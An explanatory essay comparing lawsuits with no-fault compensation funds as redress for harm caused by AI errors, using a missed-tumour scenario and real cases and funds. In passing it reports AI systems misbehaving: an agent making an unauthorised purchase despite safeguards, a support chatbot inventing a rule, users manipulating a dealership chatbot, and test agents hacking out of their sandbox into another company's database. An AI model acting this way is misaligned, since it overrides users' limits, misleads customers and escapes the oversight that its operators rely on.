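# Redress for people harmed by AI errors: lawsuits and no-fault compensation funds compared

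## What does redress for an AI error involve?

Redress is anything that puts right a harm someone has suffered. It is usually money, but it can also be the reversal of a decision, the correction of a record, an explanation or an apology. A person harmed by an artificial intelligence (AI) system's mistake can in principle seek redress by suing whoever was at fault or by claiming from a compensation fund that pays without proof of fault. Lawsuits are the usual route. No country runs a general compensation fund for harm from AI, although funds exist for some other injuries, such as those from vaccines.

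The choice between lawsuits and no-fault funds is becoming a practical one. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already uses AI to analyse scans, review X-rays and draft letters to patients, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026). The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has warned that doctors and the NHS could be sued for negligence over the tools' mistakes.

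### A missed tumour

In an invented case, a patient has a chest scan at a hospital. The hospital uses an AI tool, bought from a software company, to mark suspicious areas for the radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images. The tool marks nothing, and the radiologist sees nothing either and reports the scan as clear. Twelve months later the patient comes back with a cough, and a second scan shows a tumour. The doctors then find the tumour on the first scan too, which means treatment starts a year late.

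The software company (the developer) built the tool, the hospital (the deployer) chose it and used it on patients, and the radiologist (the clinician) signed the report. Each may have been careless in a different way. The developer may have trained the tool on too few tumours of this kind, the hospital may have told staff to hurry over scans that the tool had passed, and the radiologist may have trusted a blank result too readily. Everyone may also have taken reasonable care, and the tool may still have been wrong. The tool itself cannot be held liable. The barrister Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be liable for its conduct in the way that an employer is liable for an employee's.

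*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives guidance on how to divide responsibility in such a case. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published it in July 2026. It does not bind courts, and few AI cases have tested its reasoning yet. According to the statement, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises, the radiologist owes the patient the same duty of care with or without AI. The developer of a scan-reading tool may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make errors that radiologists would struggle to spot and that would cause harm. The hospital has a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot hand over to a supplier. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, Lavy and colleagues think that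 company is unlikely to owe a duty where the use was unforeseeable.

The error and the injury are distinct. The error is the blank result, which counts as an erroneous decision because it was wrong by the standard of the tool's task and people acted on it. The injury is the harm the year's delay did to the patient, which depends on the tumour. If the tumour grew slowly, the same operation may work as well a year later, and the error may have caused little injury. If it was already incurable, an earlier diagnosis might have brought more time or relief, but not a cure. In other patients, the delay turns a small operation into a large one or lowers the chance of survival. A late diagnosis can also do great harm without any error, if the tumour was too small for any reader to see on the first scan.

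### Errors and deliberate misuse

*Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) divides AI risks roughly into alignment failures, where a system has goals other than those people gave it; capability failures, where it malfunctions; and misuse, where it works as planned but the people behind it have malicious intentions. The missed tumour is a capability failure.

Malfunction and misalignment can be hard to tell apart from outside. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent that carried out tasks on the web, spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without authorisation, despite OpenAI's safeguards against such purchases. The episode is classified as an error in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a policy report on harms from AI agents. It could also be described as misalignment, since the agent pursued its goal past the limits its user had set. The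 label made no difference to Fowler, who had lost money because the system did its task wrongly.

Misuse differs from error because the harm is deliberate. An insurer that sets a tool to refuse valid claims gets the output it wanted, so the refusals are the insurer's wrongdoing rather than the tool's error. Courts are more willing in such cases to add punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation that serves only to punish. Lavy and colleagues limit their statement to non-deliberate harm, and Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports their view that developers are unlikely to be liable for what bad actors do with a system unless it was obviously dangerous. The founders of a fund for AI errors would also have good reason to exclude misuse, because otherwise everyone who contributes would share the bill for a wrongdoer's deliberate harm.

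Some incidents involve both deliberate misuse by users and poor deployment by a company. Haykel recounts that in December 2023, users talked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a car worth about $70,000 for one dollar. The users were manipulating the chatbot, which the dealership had barely adapted before putting it into use.

### Which harms can money repair?

The kind of harm affects how the law treats a claim as well as the remedy. *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* (Soyer and Tettenborn, 2023) sorts claims over AI by what the claimant has lost: life or bodily health, dignity and reputation, property, or money alone. It argues that people with bodily injuries should get the strongest protection because their losses are more often catastrophic and less often insured, while damaged property is usually insured. The American Law Institute, which drafts influential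 summaries of US law, also separates claims by type of harm. Its AI project covers only bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation and privacy to other projects, according to the ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

Money can pay for the care of the patient with the missed tumour and replace lost wages, but it cannot give back the lost year. Courts also award sums for pain and suffering, which are harder to calculate. A false diagnosis of cancer or dementia by an AI system is a borderline case. If it leads to needless surgery, the patient has a bodily injury. If it causes only weeks of distress, Soyer and Tettenborn think English law may give the patient nothing.

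Lost money is the easiest harm to repair, but it is hard to recover through a negligence claim. A refund would have fully compensated Fowler. But US courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), and Soyer and Tettenborn describe English law as highly restrictive too. Claimants must usually rely on a contract or on one of the limited exceptions, such as negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements made in business. A Canadian tribunal used that exception when it found for an Air Canada passenger whom a chatbot had misinformed about fares. Both routes mostly help customers who dealt directly with the company using the AI, and do much less for people who had no dealings with anyone who supplied or used it.

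Money covers only part of the loss when someone is wrongly refused a job, loan or benefit. If a welfare office pays the arrears without reversing the refusal, the payments will stop again the next month. A lender can reconsider a mortgage application, but someone else may already have bought the house. Jobs are harder still, because the employer may have hired someone else, who did nothing wrong, before the error was discovered. The realistic remedy is then money and fair consideration for the next vacancy. The record behind the decision also needs correcting. Soyer and Tettenborn give the example of an algorithm that wrongly flags an employee for misconduct. If the flag stays in the file, compensation for one lost promotion will not prevent the loss of the next.

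Damage to reputation needs a correction for the same reason. A court can award damages for a false statement, but people who read it will go on believing it until someone tells them otherwise. Lawfare also contrasts the general legal duty of care to avoid harming people's bodies and property with more limited duties over reputational and emotional harm.

Companies sometimes combine several remedies without a court's involvement. When a support chatbot at the software company Cursor invented a rule against using one subscription on several devices, and many customers cancelled, the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. A lawsuit for damages would have produced at most the refunds. A compensation fund would also provide only money, unless its founders gave it the power to order corrections.

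### Negligence, strict liability and no-fault funds

Fault-based litigation usually means a negligence claim, in which the patient must prove all of duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it by doing less than a reasonable radiologist, hospital or developer would have done. The breach must have caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened otherwise and was not too remote a consequence. The harm must also be of a kind the courts recognise.

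Strict liability does not require proof of breach. The defendant must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was, and evidence of good training, thorough testing and honest warnings does not excuse it. Legislators and courts reserve this rule for particular activities and products.

Product liability is the best-known example. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. For AI, much depends on what counts as defective. A tool that misses a few tumours in every hundred, as its documentation warned, may miss a particular patient's tumour without being defective. In Britain, the AI may not count as a product at all, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product.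 According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), radiology equipment containing AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a clinician consults probably does not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review the definition of a product.

A no-fault compensation fund handles claims outside court. According to Haykel, its administrators need only verify that harm occurred and that it falls within the categories the fund covers. The money typically comes from a levy, a compulsory payment by an industry or its customers. For the missed tumour, administrators might check whether an AI tool was used in reading the scan and whether the delay made the patient worse, but they would not consider whether the radiologist should have looked harder.

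Strict liability lies between negligence and a fund. The patient no longer has to prove fault, but still has to find the right defendant, hire a lawyer, prove what caused the injury and hope that the defendant can pay. Strict liability still makes a large difference when the radiologist reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, a situation that AI makes more common. Under negligence, Clyde & Co expect the defence to argue that there was no breach, so the claim fails. Soyer and Tettenborn object that the patient might have won had a human made the same mistake. They propose strict liability, modelled on product liability, for bodily injuries like the patient's. For damage to property, dignity or reputation, they would still require fault, but have courts judge the machine's decision as if a person had made it. The business responsible for the machine would be liable if that person would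 have been negligent.

The hospital's non-delegable duty may already close part of this gap in England. A&O Shearman reads the taskforce's statement to mean that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a tool it bought, even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. If courts agree, the hospital's liability to the patient will be close to strict, whatever happens to the claim against the radiologist.

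### Four points of comparison

The choice between lawsuits and a fund depends mainly on four things: what the injured person must prove, who gets paid, how much incentive developers have to reduce errors, and whether the people who can fix errors learn about them. An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others.

A fund that pays patients promptly without finding anyone at fault can weaken accountability, because the developer has no judgment to fear. Haykel warns that companies may under-invest in safety if they know a collective fund will pay for the harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. How serious the problem is depends on the fund's design, above all on whether developers with many errors pay more into it than developers with few.

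Harsh blame can discourage people from reporting errors. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing risks that are not yet well understood. The scan tool's developer would have the same reason not to check old scans for missed tumours, since doing so would create a list of potential claimants and the evidence for their claims.

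But lawsuits also bring out information, and a fund may do this less well. Ramakrishnan points out that claimants who must prove fault have more reason to investigate a company's precautions and internal debates than claimants who can win without proving it. Claimants before a fund typically cannot investigate these at all. *Compensation at the Crossroads*, which proposes a fund for self-driving car crashes, concedes that victims would lose both a public hearing and discovery, the procedure that forces an opponent to hand over documents.

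The taskforce's statement shows how these aims can conflict. A developer that sends out software updates to deal with risks of harm may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care towards the people at risk. A&O Shearman sees that this creates a perverse incentive to leave the software alone, but thinks the fear of liability for withholding a fix will probably outweigh it. That is plausible for errors the developer knows about, but the fear doesn't help the maker of the scan tool fix an error it never learned of, such as a missed tumour that the hospital found a year later and never reported back.

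## What happens when an injured person sues?

Most of the leading AI lawsuits are American, so suppose the hospital that missed the tumour is in the United States. In England the steps come in much the same order, but a judge would decide the case without a jury.

### Finding a lawyer

American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, which means they take a share of any winnings, often about a third, and earn nothing if the case fails. They therefore choose cases by how much the injury is worth and how much it will cost to prove. The patient's lawyer would collect the medical records and ask an independent radiologist whether a competent reader should have seen the tumour on the first scan. Many states require an expert opinion like this before a malpractice suit can go ahead.

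AI adds a difficulty at this stage, because the patient may not know that an AI tool examined the scan. The radiologist signs the report. If the records do not mention the tool, the patient's lawyer may learn of the developer only from documents the hospital hands over later, possibly after the deadline for suing the developer has passed.

People with small losses rarely find a lawyer, so they need somewhere to claim without one. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes online, is one such place, and it decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that the airline's chatbot told a grieving passenger he could book at full price and claim a bereavement discount later, and that the airline then refused the discount. Air Canada denied responsibility for what the chatbot told customers, but the tribunal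 held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not consider whether anyone who built the chatbot should pay part of that sum, and its decisions do not bind courts.

In June 2026, a German court similarly found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026).

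### Choosing whom to sue

The patient can name the radiologist, the hospital and the developer in one suit. Lawyers tend to name everyone who might be responsible, because the defendants will otherwise blame whoever was left out. AI adds potential defendants. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) mentions the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the system, and the user who gave it the task.

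Contracts between these companies may also decide which of them finally bears the cost, but they cannot take away the claim of a patient who never signed them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, complains that frontier developers use contracts with business customers to push liability onto smaller firms (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026, a summary of a model law).

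In *Mobley v. Workday*, the choice of defendant became the main dispute. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs, and that the software screened out applicants by race, age and disability. He sued Workday, although the federal discrimination laws he relied on mainly bind employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it some of the work of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

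Negligence law mostly leaves out people whose losses are purely financial. Suing under a discrimination statute, as Mobley did, gives them a claim without any bodily injury, but only if the errors fall more heavily on a protected group. An applicant rejected because the software misread a date would have no such claim.

### Getting past the motion to dismiss

The suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal grounds for the claim. Defendants often reply with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would provide a remedy for them. If the motion fails, the case continues, but the claimant still has to prove those facts.

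The patient's claim against the radiologist should pass this test easily, because it is ordinary malpractice. The developer could dispute more, starting with whether its software is a product. Existing law has produced inconsistent results for software and AI models, according to the findings in the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), another model bill.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on that point. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in October 2024 for negligence and strict product liability, among other grounds, claiming that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge accepted the product claim so far as it concerned the app's design, but not the ideas the chatbot expressed. UIC Law Library's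 *AI as a Product* counts the ruling among recent cases that are beginning to treat AI systems as products.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats design liability as the most immediate legal danger for AI companies because of this ruling. But the judge ruled only on a motion to dismiss. She did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death, and she left open whether the constitutional protection of speech covers a chatbot's output. Bexis (2025), a blogger on drug and device law, observed in December that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot suits. A month later, Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no jury will answer those questions in her case. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Strict liability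 is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*.

Patients who sue health insurers over algorithmic refusals have relied on contract law instead. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the claimants allege that the insurer used an algorithm, nH Predict, to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors had recommended. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because they were displaced by the federal law on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. The contract claim rests on policy documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The patients can therefore win by showing that the algorithm made the decisions instead, without arguing over its accuracy. The judge did not rule on whether it had done so, or on whether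 any refusal was wrong.

### Documents and experts

If the missed-tumour claim survives, discovery begins. The patient's lawyer would ask for the scan, the tool's output, its error rates in testing, earlier complaints about it and the hospital's instructions to staff. The developer would probably object that some of this is a trade secret, and the judge might limit who could see it. The developer may also have replaced the version that read the scan by the time of the suit, so the lawyer should demand early that the company keep a copy. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about a break-in by its agents.

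*Benavides v. Tesla* showed how much can depend on such records. In 2019 a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on went through a junction in Florida and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle. Tesla said it did not have important data from the crash, but an expert working for the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer. A claimant who could not afford such an expert, or whose evidence was stored only on the developer's servers, would have had to accept the company's answer.

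The patient needs several experts. A radiologist would say what a competent reader should have seen, and a cancer specialist would say what difference the year made. To sue the developer, the patient would also need a machine learning specialist, who might rerun the tool on the old scan. Judges can exclude experts whose methods they find unreliable, a real risk in a field with few settled methods.

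Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to examine how an AI system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she argues, a court may infer fault from that alone. A missed tumour is weaker evidence that the developer was careless, because even a good tool misses some tumours.

### Settlement, trial and appeal

Most injury suits settle before trial, usually on confidential terms and without an admission of liability. A settlement brings the patient money sooner and removes the risk of losing. But it gives later patients' lawyers no ruling to cite, which matters more in AI cases than in road accident cases, where thousands of rulings already exist.

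If nobody settles, a jury would decide who was at fault, what share of the blame each defendant bears and how much compensation to award. Many states cap compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases. The caps generally protect doctors and hospitals, so a claim against the developer could be worth more than the same claim against the radiologist.

*Benavides* went to a verdict. The claimants argued that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had failed to warn of the system's limits. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone and admitted his own fault. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. It valued the claimants' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and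 in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame both a person and an automated system for the same accident and divide the damages. It does not bind other courts, and it concerned a system that a human was supposed to supervise. The radiologist who trusted a blank result is in a similar position to the driver, though a jury might well be more lenient because the radiologist was looking at the scan.

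An appeal can take a year or more, and usually focuses on errors of law rather than re-examining the facts. Unlike trial rulings, appeal rulings set precedents. An appeal ruling approving or rejecting the theory used against Tesla would therefore affect AI cases well beyond cars.

### When a state sues

Governments can sue too, not only victims. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked out of the test system and into the database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The allegation resembles a negligence claim because it concerns whether the company took adequate precautions. The suit is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on whether the safeguards were inadequate or whether OpenAI is legally responsible for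 what the agents did.

A state has investigators and a budget that few private claimants can match. But the penalties it wins normally go to the government, so anyone the agents harmed may still need to bring a separate claim. Private suits are also increasing. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen against OpenAI, with allegations that included wrongful death and mental distress. According to Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), the parents of Bowen Wan sued the company in October, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that this led to her death.

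### The American argument of autumn 2026

These suits became part of a wider political argument after the Hugging Face break-in. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Bessent has ruled out a "liability shield" for AI companies. He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

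The administration's position is somewhat inconsistent. In March 2026 a White House policy framework advised states against holding developers responsible when other people use their models to break the law, according to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026). Injury law in the United States is mostly state law, so such a limit would remove some of the liability Bessent wants to rely on. Supporters of such limits say a single federal standard would serve the public better than the current mix of state laws, The Fulcrum reports. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would put a federal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

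Existing law also has gaps. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting by itself. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, with nobody liable. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but that this is no argument against regulation. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and liability and regulation can work together. By contrast, Haykel describes a bargain in which developers would get immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and disclosure.

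Several proposals would fill the gaps with new liability:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want operators and developers of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, Stanciuc adds, so fault would still matter.
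- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.
- The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability for frontier developers, limited to catastrophes. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

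### Is advanced AI abnormally dangerous?

Some lawyers think courts could impose strict liability without a new statute. American law already does so for "abnormally dangerous" activities that remain risky however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite. The business law professor Deven Desai, writing in Factkeepers, cites an 1868 English decision that anyone who keeps a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must pay for the damage when it does. He sees a parallel in a company that loses control of software it built to stay in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer or network. The industry's own warnings about its products would help the claimant.

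The main argument for strict liability is that courts examine too little in negligence cases. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares AI developers with drivers. After a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk it imposed on other people. Similarly, a developer that carries out all the standard tests will probably escape liability, even if its engineers know that the safeguards may fail, because the court does not examine the decision to release the model. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the consequences of that decision, and would have a reason to wait if the best available safeguards were not good enough.

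Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to work out from the latest research what reasonable care requires. This partly answers the warning in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in unintended ways. Courts would still have to decide whether a model caused the harm and which AI systems count as abnormally dangerous.

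Strict liability faces substantial legal obstacles. An activity in common usage does not qualify, and chatbots are now very common. Desai concedes that this is a problem but thinks the argument is stronger for "rogue" systems that are not available to most people. Porcaro accepts that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, while many AI incidents involve stolen data or lost money. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. He still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. Given these obstacles, legislation looks like the more realistic route to strict liability.

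Even strict liability has a limit, because no company can pay for a disaster larger than its assets and insurance. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses. A company whose system did modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe would pay for that risk as well as the harm. The size of the disasters these damages could reflect depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. With 1,000, they could reflect harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only 10, the limit would be 10 times that loss, which Weil thinks is probably too low to deter the most extreme risks. Courts would also need a way to estimate the size of a disaster that did not happen, and Weil admits that the methods still need developing.

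### Open models and the split between developer and user

Strict liability might curtail open-source AI, as Kahn warns. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies or monitor how people use them. If it is liable for any harm that follows, it may stop publishing. The Future of Life Institute would limit this liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm and to the five years after release. That would protect most small developers, whose models fall outside the bill anyway. It would do less for a large company deciding whether to publish a powerful model, because five years is a long time to be liable for strangers' modifications. But supporters of the bill could fairly reply that if a model is too dangerous for its developer to accept liability for it, it should not be public.

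A more general objection is that the user often contributes to the harm. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* criticises a Senate bill that would make providers liable when customers use their tools to break financial law, unless the providers take reasonable steps to prevent it. It argues that legislators are tempted to pursue whoever has the most money, and that this assigns blame clumsily. Kahn suggests that strict liability could also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself.

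Supporters of strict liability disagree about who should be liable. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the user might be "jointly and severally" liable, so the victim could collect the full sum from either and leave them to divide it. This keeps users careful, but might bankrupt a small business over a flaw it could not have found. The Future of Life Institute would make frontier developers strictly liable, but not hosts, deployers or users. That puts the cost on the companies best able to change the model. Careless deployers would have less to fear, although they could still be sued for ordinary negligence.

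The patient with the missed tumour would gain little from most of these proposals. The Hawley–Murphy bill concerns hacking, the CLAIM Act concerns agents, and the institute's model law excludes narrow, single-task tools and any harm below its threshold. An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would help more. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. It covers software that assists in decisions, and a deployer could ask the court to remove it from the case if the developer is available and solvent, as National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains. The patient could sue the tool's developer without first having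 to argue that software is a product. But even the bill's strict liability claim requires a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, Bexis notes, so the patient would still have to prove that the tool was defective, not just that it missed one tumour.

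## How does a no-fault compensation fund work?

In New Zealand, the patient with the missed tumour could not sue the hospital for compensation, and would have less reason to, because they could claim from the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC). The ACC is a state body that pays for injuries from accidents and medical treatment without deciding who was to blame.

A no-fault compensation fund needs rules about who and what it covers, what claimants must show, how much it pays and who finances it. It also needs rules about whether claimants may also sue, who hears appeals, and whether the fund can recover what it pays out from a wrongdoer. These rules differ widely between New Zealand's scheme, American workers' compensation, Nordic patient insurance and the US vaccine injury programme, largely because each began as a bargain between different groups.

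### The bargain behind each fund

Workers' compensation is the oldest of the four. Before it, injured American workers had to prove that their employer was negligent, and they could still lose if the employer showed that they had accepted the danger, that they had been careless too, or that a fellow worker was to blame. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states dropped the fault requirement and made employers pay for almost every accident at work. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, credit the change to coalitions of workers, employers and insurers. Workers gave up negligence claims against their employers, which in principle could have recovered the whole loss, and accepted at most two-thirds of their lost income. Employers paid more often but no longer risked a large verdict, and they recovered part of the cost by paying non-union workers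 less. Workers could not easily have bought the same protection themselves, partly because insurers knew too little about individual workers to offer them enough accident cover.

New Zealand extended the idea to everyone. In 1967 a royal commission found that administration used up more than 40% of the money in the existing system, and it recommended a scheme based on victims' needs rather than wrongdoers' liability. Parliament agreed in 1972, and the scheme began on 1 April 1974. People gave up the right to sue for compensation over any injury the scheme covered, and in return they were covered even for accidents that were nobody's fault or their own. Employers, drivers and doctors contributed through levies and taxes and no longer had to defend such suits. The current *Accident Compensation Act 2001* describes this exchange as a "social contract".

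Sweden's no-fault patient insurance leaves patients free to sue if they prefer. *The Swedish system for compensation of patient injuries* (Johansson, 2010) reports that the insurance began in 1975 as a voluntary arrangement, which a statute replaced in 1997. The statute requires every care provider to carry insurance, so a patient's cover no longer depends on the clinic's choice. Hospitals benefit because few patients sue, and doctors can help a patient claim without admitting negligence. Denmark's scheme, which dates from 1992, took away most of the right to sue.

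The American vaccine programme came out of a supply crisis. In the early 1980s parents sued over injuries they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine, prices rose steeply, and several manufacturers stopped making it. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, and the programme opened two years later. Families had to apply to it before they could sue a manufacturer. Manufacturers gained protection from most lawsuits and kept supplying vaccines. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) describes such programmes as deliberate attempts to compensate people harmed by a socially valuable technology while preserving the conditions for innovation. The government also had a reason to pay because states require most children to be vaccinated before they start school, so it would be hard to leave the few who are injured to bear the cost.

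AI developers would probably prefer the vaccine bargain because it protects the maker of a product. But the case for protecting vaccine makers was unusually strong, because vaccines were becoming scarce and unvaccinated children put others at risk. Lawsuits have caused no comparable shortage of AI tools, and nobody has to use a chatbot. Hospital patients, however, have little say in which software reads their scans, so the argument from compulsion has some force for them.

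### Who and what a fund covers

Because claimants do not have to prove fault, disputes with administrators are about which injuries the fund covers. In workers' compensation, the injury must arise out of and in the course of employment. The vaccine programme covers vaccines on an official list, and the effects must usually last more than six months. Nordic patient insurance covers avoidable injuries from health care, plus some infections and accidents.

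New Zealand's scheme has the broadest scope. It covers tourists as well as residents, and even workers hurt while "skylarking" on the job qualify. But it generally excludes illness. The New Zealand Court of Appeal explains in *ACC v AZ* (2023) that the scheme does not cover a personal injury caused wholly or substantially by disease, unless an exception applies, such as the one for treatment injuries. Someone disabled by a stroke may therefore receive much less support than someone disabled to the same degree by a fall.

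All four systems compensate for personal injury, so a loan applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects would get nothing from any of them. In New Zealand, distress alone rarely qualifies. Mental injury is covered if it results from a physical injury, certain crimes, or a single traumatic event that a worker experiences directly. A patient who spends weeks in fear because of a false AI diagnosis, but suffers no physical harm, would normally not be covered.

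Within these limits, a no-fault fund can still use a milder test of fault. The main test in Sweden and Denmark is whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. This is more generous than negligence, because it compares the treatment with what a good specialist would have done, rather than a merely acceptable one, and the patient does not have to name the person who fell short. But it still compares what happened with what should have happened. New Zealand's test was once closer to negligence. Until July 2005, patients had to show "medical misadventure", which often meant proving that a health professional had failed to take reasonable care. Parliament then replaced it with the present test of treatment injury.

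### Paying out and paying in

Funds usually pay less for a given injury than a successful lawsuit would. ACC replaces 80% of lost earnings, pays for treatment and rehabilitation, and adds a lump sum only for permanent impairment above a threshold. American workers' compensation also pays a fraction of wages, and its early laws made workers wait three days to two weeks for payments to begin. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, a dead worker's widow and children could receive 45% of his wage, up to $10 a week, for up to 300 weeks. The vaccine programme pays for medical care and lost earnings, but the 1986 Act capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000.

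Sweden and Denmark calculate awards under the same statutes as their courts, rather than on a reduced scale, and then subtract a small deductible. Sweden's *Patient Injuries Act* (1996) sets the deductible at a twentieth of an official amount that follows inflation, or about 3,000 kronor. The limit for each patient is 200 times that official amount, or nearly 12 million kronor. The Danish deductible was 7,300 kroner in 2017 and rises every year.

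No-fault funds get their money from different sources. American employers pay insurance premiums, and by the early twentieth century insurers had begun, to a limited extent, to charge dangerous workplaces more. In New Zealand, employers, earners, vehicle owners and taxpayers pay into separate accounts. The account for treatment injuries is funded by earners' levies and general taxation, so doctors and hospitals pay no levy for the injuries they cause. Danish regions pay for injuries in public hospitals, while private hospitals and clinics have had to buy their own insurance since 2013, according to the official statistics in *Behandlingsskader Landstal 2024* (2025).

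Only the vaccine programme is funded by a tax on the product. Congress set the tax at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a charge on each scan the tool reads. Under the New Zealand and Nordic rules, the developer pays nothing in advance towards injuries caused by the tool's errors, unless it contributes as an employer or taxpayer.

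### Can claimants still sue?

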